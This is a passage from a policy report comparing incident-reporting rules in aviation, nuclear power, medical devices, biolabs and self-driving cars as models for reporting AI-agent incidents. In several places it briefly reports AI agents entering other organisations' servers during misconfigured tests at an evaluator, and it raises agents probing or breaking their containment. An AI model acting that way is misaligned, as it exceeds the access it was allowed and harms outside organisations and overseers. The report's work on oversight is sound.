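*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of breach laws, uses FTC data on identity theft from 2002 to 2009. American states adopted these laws at different times, so the study could compare changes in states that had adopted one with changes over the same period in states that had not, while allowing for lasting differences between states. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

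The true effect could be larger. Companies that had to notify customers in one state sometimes notified customers everywhere, so people in states without a law may also have benefited. The FTC's figures also depend on victims reporting the crime, and people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to report it, which would make the laws look less useful than they were.

*More than a Suspect* (Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, 2020) found that breach laws slightly reduced the rate of identity theft in American data from 2005 to 2017. It also found that when attorneys general publish breach notices, the wider security community learns about breaches it might otherwise miss. That benefit seems more relevant to AI agents than the effect on identity theft, because other organisations can then check whether the same agent has reached them.

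Studies of breach notices help explain the small effect. In a RAND survey by Lillian Ablon and colleagues (2016), 44% of people who had received a notice already knew about the breach from another source. Most accepted free credit monitoring when a company offered it, but only 11% stopped dealing with the company. Yixin Zou and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices and rated 97% of them difficult or fairly difficult to read. The Identity Theft Resource Center found that 70% of notices did not describe the type of attack, according to Latina Lista's *A Record Year for Breaches, and Still No National Privacy Law* (2026).

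Critics also argue that people receive too many notices to pay attention to any of them. Cascade PBS (2024) reported that residents of Washington, a state of almost 8 million people, received 11.6 million notices in one year. The total in the latest annual report was more than 3.5 million (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *AG’s annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians’ personal information*). Such volumes might make notices easy to ignore, but the figures don't measure how many people ignored them. The total can also change greatly from year to year because a single large breach can produce millions of notices.

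Companies have made a similar complaint about reports to government. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records their concern that CIRCIA's proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. A rule that required a report every time an AI agent filled in the wrong web form could flood an agency in the same way.

The complaint is weaker when an operator notifies an affected organisation directly. One message to a security team is easier to act on than millions of letters to customers, and the team can fix the weakness, while a customer cannot easily replace a Social Security number. But nobody appears to have measured how often organisations act on such messages from AI operators, and the 6.1% reduction in identity theft is a poor basis for predicting how much a similar duty would help those organisations.

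## How do aviation, nuclear power and medical devices report accidents and near misses?

In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, the main duty to report falls on whoever ran or made the equipment that failed. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws mostly require the report from the organisation that suffered the intrusion. A company whose AI agent has entered somebody else's computers is closer to the position of the operator or manufacturer. All three industries also collect reports of events that harmed nobody.

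### Aviation's compulsory notice

Federal regulations require US aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident (eCFR). An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The same duty applies to a list of serious incidents, such as a flight control failure. Operators must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after an incident they must file one only if the NTSB asks (eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed*).

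The list includes some near misses. According to FindLaw's *Immediate notification*, an airline must give notice if its aircraft lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway, or if someone has to act immediately to avoid a collision on a runway. The airline does not have to estimate how many people might have died.

The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations, but cannot write rules or impose fines. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* says that Congress removed the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. An investigator inside the department might have had to blame a crash on colleagues' rules.

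Companies involved in an accident can take part in the investigation, and US law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They think that the Board's investigations are more collaborative because it has no regulatory power, and that companies take part to see the evidence.

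### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

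The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which doesn't regulate or punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts voluntary reports from anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

The FAA pays for the system and encourages people to use it by waiving penalties. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the terms. Somebody who breaks an aviation rule will not face a fine or a suspended licence if they report the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence.

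The protection is narrower than immunity. The FAA can still record that the person broke the rule, and reporting does not protect a pilot who broke it on purpose. The protection is meant for honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident, which the FAA might otherwise never hear about.

Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender with questions. Staff then remove anything that identifies the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, because NASA has no power to do so.

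The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a navigation beacon where the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for circling aircraft. An FAA office confirmed the mismatch and arranged to correct the charts.

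NASA also says the reports considerably influenced the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. The rule mattered far more than one corrected chart, but it is harder to tell how much the reports contributed to it.

NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. NASA also warns that an airport may appear more dangerous simply because its pilots know about the system and are more willing to report. The number of reports about a type of event is therefore only a minimum for how many such events occurred.

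### A collision after years of warnings

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on board. A year later, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presented the Board's analysis to Congress. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a system with many warnings that nobody had used.

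Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. From October 2021 to December 2024, an automated FAA system detected helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because many of the encounters the system detected would not have alarmed anyone.

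In March 2025 FlightGlobal reported 15,214 such events and quoted Homendy as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The later analysis makes an automated source much more likely, because its figure of 390 a month comes to 15,210 over those 39 months, which is nearly the same total.

The same automated system produced 874 preliminary reports of possible danger around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but an encounter can be dangerous even when everyone follows the rules. After a near-collision in 2013, controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, without success.

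Helicopter operators were largely unaware of their encounters with airliners. The airliners' equipment warned their crews about nearby aircraft, but a helicopter without that equipment received no warning, so its pilot might never learn of the encounter. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Board has recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such events while the data still exists. An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered is in a similar position, because it may have deleted its logs by the time it learns of the entry.

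Evidence is mixed on whether staff felt free to report. An NTSB staff member told the Board that managers "often discouraged filing reports", according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. But controllers said they were comfortable using their own confidential programme, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. More reports would probably not have helped much, because NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had the data but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time.

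The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so it was reviewing reports about its own work. Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may avoid seeking reports that could damage its reputation. The NTSB is independent and had no such reason to hold back, and it named the FAA's failures in the official cause of the collision. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB called for restrictions on the helicopter route, and three days later the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts.

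### Nuclear power: hours, then 60 days

A company that runs a nuclear reactor in the US must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, within hours of certain events and send a written report later. The table gives the main requirements as they stood in 2025. In May of that year, the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations by late 2026, so some details may have changed.

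| Deadline | Examples of what the company must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; a deliberate departure from licence conditions to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the licence requires; most unplanned automatic shutdowns; a safety event about which the company plans a press release |
| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; a condition that the plant's safety analysis did not cover and that significantly reduces safety; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
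| 60 days | A written account of the event, its causes and the repairs, for most of these events and some others |

Few of these triggers require an injury. Many of the events would count as near misses under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use for AI. The company does not have to judge how close the plant came to disaster, because the rule lists the conditions it must report.

A company can withdraw its notice if later analysis shows that the event did not have to be reported, which makes a deadline of a few hours more reasonable. The NRC publishes the notices and the written reports, which name the plant. In recent years it has received a few hundred written reports annually from a little over 90 reactors.

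Unlike NASA, the NRC does not offer confidentiality and can penalise a company for a violation that its report reveals. Concealment is still risky because the NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant, whereas AI companies' test facilities have no permanent government inspectors.

### A scale from 0 to 7

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates events from 0, for no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents.

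Raters consider harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and damage to the layers of protection that prevent accidents. An event that weakens only those layers can reach level 3 even if no radiation escapes. An equivalent scale for AI agents could rate a test as serious if several containment measures failed and outsiders escaped harm only by luck.

Officials use the scale to explain events to the public, and it does not determine the NRC's deadlines. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5, and to 7 a month after the earthquake. A reporting duty that depended on a settled rating of 7 would have delayed the first notice by a month.

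### Sharing experience between reactors

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recognised the problem in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where much the same sequence of events led to a partial meltdown in March 1979.

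As with the two flights near Dulles, one organisation had survived a mistake that later caused a disaster at another.

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It studies events at members' plants, circulates the lessons and sends teams to assess each plant. Members share details with one another that the public does not see. A worldwide association followed in 1989, after Chernobyl. Governments also exchange reports through the IAEA, which runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, according to Wei and Heim.

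In 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told plants of similar design about the cracks and asked those most at risk to inspect their own lids by the end of the year.

Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the NRC to let the reactor keep running until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. Without the warning from Oconee, the lining might have burst before anyone found the damage. But the owner had given the NRC inaccurate information about earlier inspections, and the NRC had accepted a delay that spared the company an early shutdown. The company later paid more than $33 million in penalties and related payments.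 The NRC ordered regular lid inspections at all plants of this general type.

### Medical devices: reporting what might happen next time

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from device manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals. It also accepts voluntary reports from doctors and patients, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, in which Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 American reporting systems.

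A manufacturer has 30 days to report once it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It does not have to establish the cause first, and a report is not an admission that the device was to blame. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA asks for faster reports.

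The 30-day duty also applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, requires loss of control of a model to be reported only if somebody dies or is injured.

Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone. Information therefore goes from the hospital to the company that can study the product. With an AI agent, it often has to go the other way, from the operator to the affected organisation.

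The FDA receives more than 2 million medical device reports a year and publishes most of them without patients' names. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports, according to an estimate that Wei and Heim cite. The reports are most clearly useful when devices from several companies share a problem. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports involving infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. These showed recurring software faults and confusing controls in pumps from several manufacturers, a pattern that a single hospital could hardly have discovered. In 2010, the FDA began asking manufacturers for more evidence that new pumps were safe before allowing their sale.

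The reporting system failed with power morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue so that surgeons can remove it through a small opening. If a woman had an undetected cancer in her uterus, the tool could spread it through her abdomen. The FDA had allowed the first of these tools onto the market in 1991 but received no report of this until December 2013, when a doctor harmed by the procedure made her case public. Over the next three years it received 285 reports. The tools had worked as designed, which may be why hospital staff did not think of the spread of cancer as a device problem.

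### How much goes unreported

The best-known figure for devices comes from the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 1986 it found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA, and that more serious problems were even less likely to be reported. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals four years later, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate today. But when the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after the morcellator cases, it found that some had not submitted required reports.

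Manufacturers submit some reports late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than 4 million reports from manufacturers, covering 2019 to 2022. About 71% met the 30-day deadline, and about 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many of the remaining reports lacked usable dates.

Regulators can also receive reports that no one else sees. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries of known problems outside its public database. In 2019, after journalists revealed the extent of this practice, the FDA ended it and released data on more than 5 million events.

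Collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported much more often. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% are reported to the FAA. A dead bird on a runway is easy to recognise, and a pilot has little to lose by reporting it. An agent's access to another organisation's server is harder to recognise, and whoever reports it has more to lose.

### The systems side by side

| | NTSB notice | NASA's ASRS | NRC reports | FDA device reports |
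|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accident or listed serious incident | Anything the sender thinks unsafe | Emergency or listed plant condition | Death or serious injury possibly linked to a device; malfunction likely to cause one if repeated |
| Who reports | Aircraft operator | Any individual | Company running the reactor | Manufacturer, importer or hospital |
| Recipient | Independent investigator | Neutral agency | Regulator | Regulator; manufacturer too for hospital reports |
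| Clock | Immediately; written report 10 days after an accident | None, but 10 days to gain protection | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report in 60 days | 30 days or 5 working days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals |
| Confidentiality | Board publishes its findings | NASA removes names and destroys originals | Mostly public, with the plant named | Mostly public, without patients' names |
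| Use | Finding causes and making recommendations | Alerts, research and newsletters | Inspection, enforcement and warnings to other plants | Recalls, warnings and new requirements |
| Volume a year | About 1,200 accidents | 106,087 in 2023 | A few hundred written reports | More than 2 million |

### Did reporting make these industries safer?

Aviation and nuclear power became much safer while these reporting systems were in use. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no passenger flight by a US airline had an accident that killed more than one person. The average American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the 2000s.

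Over the same years, airliners also gained more reliable engines and equipment that warns of high ground, and the NRC demanded better training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. Some of these improvements drew on incident reports, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of reporting. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

Researchers cannot compare groups with and without these systems, as they did for breach-notice laws, because the NRC's rules applied to every US reactor at once and ASRS opened to all of American aviation. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. ASRS received about 22 times as many reports a month in 2023 as in its early days, which does not mean that flying had become 22 times as dangerous.

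The railways are a rough test of how much the design of ASRS explains its success. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its close-call reporting system on ASRS and also had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

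Individual cases give firmer evidence. The FAA corrected its charts because of an alert, and Davis-Besse inspected its reactor lid because of what workers had found at Oconee. Such cases show that reports can prevent harm, but not how often they do, or whether regulators would have prevented more harm by spending the same money on inspections.

### Testing the nine-industry lessons

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices:

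- whether its goal is to learn from events or to hold somebody accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how far a danger must develop before it becomes reportable
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

They argue that learning and accountability usually need separate systems, because people will not volunteer mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation fits this argument well. Nuclear power fits it only partly, because companies share lessons through their own institute but also send the regulator detailed public accounts of their failures. A regulator can evidently learn a lot from compulsory reports if it has inspectors on site to check them.

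Wei and Heim's observation that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary fits aviation, nuclear power and medical devices less well. Airlines must report landings on the wrong runway, reactor operators must report weakened safety systems, and device makers must report dangerous malfunctions. Wei and Heim accept that near-miss reporting could be compulsory, and these cases suggest that compulsory reporting works best when the law describes a recognisable event.

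Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow compulsory duty to report severe events and leaving the rest to voluntary reports, so that agencies aren't flooded with trivial ones. That aim is sensible, but a trigger can be narrow without requiring severe harm. For example, a landing on the wrong runway is rare and easy to identify, even if no one is hurt.

Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each may know something different. The Washington collision shows that collecting reports is not enough. Pilots, controllers and automated systems had all given warnings, but each organisation reviewed its own part, and the FAA failed to act on the combined evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. The NTSB's record supports that proposal. However,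 the Board's full investigation came after 67 people had died, so an AI investigator would also need authority to examine a pattern of near misses.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of others. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so removing the developer's name from an account of the Hugging Face attack would not conceal which company it was. ASRS also protects individuals who hold licences that the FAA can suspend. AI engineers need no such licence, so a regulator would have to offer them or their employers something else in return for reporting.

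Another difference is that power companies in different regions seldom compete for customers, and an accident at one reactor can turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete directly, and details of a failed training run may show rivals how a developer builds its models. For this reason, Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would volunteer the kind of information that aviation companies do. They add that labour unions, which help run some aviation programmes, barely exist in AI.

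A small industry has the advantage that a warning can reach everyone quickly. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests at the same outside evaluator, Irregular. A warning after the first case might have prevented the others, just as one might have prevented the accidents at Dulles and Three Mile Island. But somebody has to notice the first case, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its own.

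The NRC can list reportable conditions because engineers have studied reactors for decades and know which barriers prevent a meltdown. Nobody has an equally settled list for AI agents. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an alternative based partly on nuclear and aviation rules. Before releasing a model, a developer would set out the claims supporting its view that the model poses no threat to national security. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of those claims.

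The idea resembles the NRC's requirement to report a condition that a plant's safety analysis did not cover, and it can catch failures that nobody thought to list. But a developer that made vaguer claims might have less to report. The proposal also applies only to publicly released models, while most of the known 2026 incidents happened during tests or training. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such a case for internal use too.

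AI products also change much faster. A reactor design stays in service for decades, so a report can remain useful to other plants for years. An AI developer might replace a model before finishing a 60-day report on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about two days after the company took its compromised package store offline, so a written report due two months later could not have stopped them.

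Some lessons apply to more than one model, because an open network connection is dangerous whichever agent finds it. Unlike crash investigators, investigators of AI incidents can also rerun a preserved model from just before it went wrong.

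## What must laboratories and self-driving car companies report when a test goes wrong?

Most of the known 2026 AI incidents happened during training or testing. US rules require biological laboratories and self-driving car companies to report failures that happen while they are studying or testing something dangerous. This makes them a closer comparison than airliners, reactors and medical devices, where most reports concern equipment already in service. Laboratories try to keep the danger inside a room, while car companies test their software on public streets, among people who never agreed to take part.

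Failures in a laboratory can also harm people outside it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory, and Ortega cites a count of 68 deaths within six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

### Four levels of containment

American laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the hazard. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe the levels in a shared manual. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

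| Level | Typical hazard | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing and protective clothing |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous infections | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Serious or fatal diseases that people can catch by breathing | Tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work with the microbe; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows into the laboratory, not out |
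| 4 | Often fatal diseases, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply; an isolated zone; filtered exhaust air; a shower on leaving |

The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Staff can test a patient's sample for anthrax at level 2, but growing large quantities of the bacteria calls for level 3.

Operators of AI agents could grade their tests in a similar way, with stricter isolation for hacking tests than for tests of arithmetic. But biologists usually know roughly what a microbe can do before they choose a level, whereas operators often run an AI evaluation to find out what a model can do. The manual addresses a similar problem by requiring laboratories to handle a close relative of a level 4 microbe at level 4 until they have enough evidence to move it. An operator could likewise assume that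 a new model is at least as capable as the strongest one it has tested. Even so, a laboratory's clean record is more reassuring than an AI operator's, because an AI agent might search for faults in its containment, which a microbe cannot do.

### Theft, loss and release

CDC and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) jointly regulate a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Two 2002 laws require the agencies to tell Congress each year how many thefts, losses and releases people have reported, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021).

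Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must notify the programme immediately. A loss means a laboratory cannot account for some of its material, and a release means a worker has been exposed or the material has got past the primary barriers. The first notice of a theft or loss must identify the material and estimate how much is missing and when it disappeared. For animal diseases, a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires a completed form within seven calendar days.

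The primary barrier is the equipment closest to the microbe, such as a ventilated cabinet. A spill on the laboratory floor is outside that barrier, so the laboratory must report it even if nothing leaves the room and nobody falls ill. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agent that broke out of its virtual machine before a firewall stopped it.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received reports of 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. Nobody became ill, and nothing spread outside a laboratory. Employers gave 945 people medical checks or treatment as a precaution. In one of the nine losses, the missing material was later found. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using material without updating the inventory.

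Laboratories that were not registered to hold these pathogens filed 190 of the 273 release reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. These laboratories include those in hospitals, where staff may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knows what is in it. Most of the reported exposures therefore happened where nobody had planned for the hazard. The open connection at Irregular was similar, because the precautions depended on a mistaken belief about the environment.

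A report in a collection of records from USDA (2022) lists 193 releases and eight losses for 2018. Reported releases were 41% higher in 2024. Laboratories may have become less careful, but they may instead have handled more samples or reported a larger share of their accidents.

### What the list leaves out

The duty covers only listed pathogens. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although certain engineered hybrids of it and the earlier SARS virus are. So a worker who pricks a finger while handling the ordinary virus does not have to report it to the programme, though other rules may apply.

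The programme also exempts some weakened strains. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after becoming infected with one of them, a strain of plague. An undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body probably made the strain far more dangerous to him. Because his strain was exempt, the programme can correctly state that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness, since an agent running on an unlisted model can still enter somebody's server.

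A laboratory also cannot report a release it does not know about. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live spores in a sample of anthrax that a US Army laboratory in Utah had supposedly killed. The Army then discovered that it had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade.

Some laboratories do not report incidents they know about. A worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, during an experiment in 2006. The university told CDC only a year later, after a campaign group had asked for its records. CDC suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

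The regulators have advantages that no AI regulator has. They know which organisations are registered to hold listed pathogens (230 at the end of 2024), approve the rooms and check the staff against FBI records. They carried out 196 inspections that year, and some inspections are unannounced. But in 2017 the Government Accountability Office pointed out that the programme was not fully independent, because CDC and USDA run laboratories that it oversees.

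### California's reports on test cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test self-driving cars on public roads. Under the rules in force in 2025, a permit holder had to report within ten days any collision that caused injury or property damage, however slight.

Test permit holders also had to file a yearly report of disengagements. A disengagement happens when the software fails, or when safety requires the test driver to take over. Many disengagements are near misses. The report also gave the miles each car drove in self-driving mode, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

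The resulting figure is a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco. Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. If the public treats a low number as a sign of success, a company has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over, which could make testing more dangerous. In 2025 the department proposed changing its reporting rules to also cover events such as hard braking and cars stranded in traffic.

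### The federal crash order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, uses an existing legal power to order companies to report crashes. It served its first order on 108 companies in June 2021 and gave them 24 hours to report the most serious crashes (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). It amended the order that August and again in 2023 and 2025.

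The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers self-driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. It applies to a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended.

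| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

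The deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. The company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts. It must also send an update if it receives important new information about a crash in the five-day category. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

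The order expressly covers prototypes. It applies if the road was open to the public, whether or not the product was on sale. The EU AI Act is much less clear about models that have not reached the market.

NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now and said it planned to turn it into a regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It rejected requests to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification, which it said would delay reports that are meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year. Each report or update takes roughly two hours, so an average company would spend about 175 hours a year on them.

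Critics think the 2025 version of the crash reporting program requires too little. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that it drops some reporting requirements and does little about companies that fail to report crashes.

The definition of a crash also excludes incidents without a physical impact. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A car that delays an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the order does not require a report. NHTSA found the pattern anyway, which suggests that a regulator needs sources of information besides compulsory reports.

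### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

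Cruise staff met officials the next day. They planned to show a video without explaining it, and they did not mention the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise also had to report to NHTSA within one day under the version of the order then in force. Its report described the collision but left out the dragging, and so did its update ten days later.

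| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision in September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine in November 2024, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

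A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors suggests that the firm was too lenient.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors, but losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned the following month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

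The Cruise case shows that regulators can police the content of a report, but the crash was easier to investigate than an AI agent's actions might be. There was a video, the crash happened in a busy street, and agencies could compare what Cruise had told each of them. When an AI agent enters a server, the operator may hold the only full transcript. The only independent record may be the affected organisation's logs, which the organisation may already have deleted.

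### Counting miles and counting runs

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of AI incidents means little unless we also know how many opportunities there were for them to occur. If reported incidents double in a year, the systems may have become less safe, people may have become better at noticing failures, or companies may have used the systems twice as much.

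Santoro considers self-driving cars an exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. They can do this only where mileage is available, and the federal order, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they travel. In 2026 the agency declined to add a mileage requirement. The figures have to come from elsewhere, such as California's reports or companies that publish their own mileage, as Waymo does.

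Crash counts can be misleading. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. For the same reason, an AI operator that monitors its agents closely could look worse than one that doesn't.

It is also unclear what to count as exposure for AI agents. Anthropic and the British institute counted affected runs, but a run can last minutes or days. The invented figures below show how much the choice of what to count matters.

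| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 6 | 2 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Average length of a run | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 0.06 | 2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.72 | 0.2 |

Operator B looks about 33 times worse per run, but operator A looks more than three times worse per hour. Neither rate accounts for the agents' internet access or the difficulty of their tasks. A regulator would probably need the number of runs, their total length and how many had access to outside networks. Operators should already have most of this information, since they schedule and pay for the computing time.

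### How far the comparison goes

The rules for laboratories and self-driving cars, like those for aviation and nuclear power, require reports of recognisable events whether or not they cause serious harm. A laboratory, for example, must report a spill without first deciding whether it could have started an epidemic.

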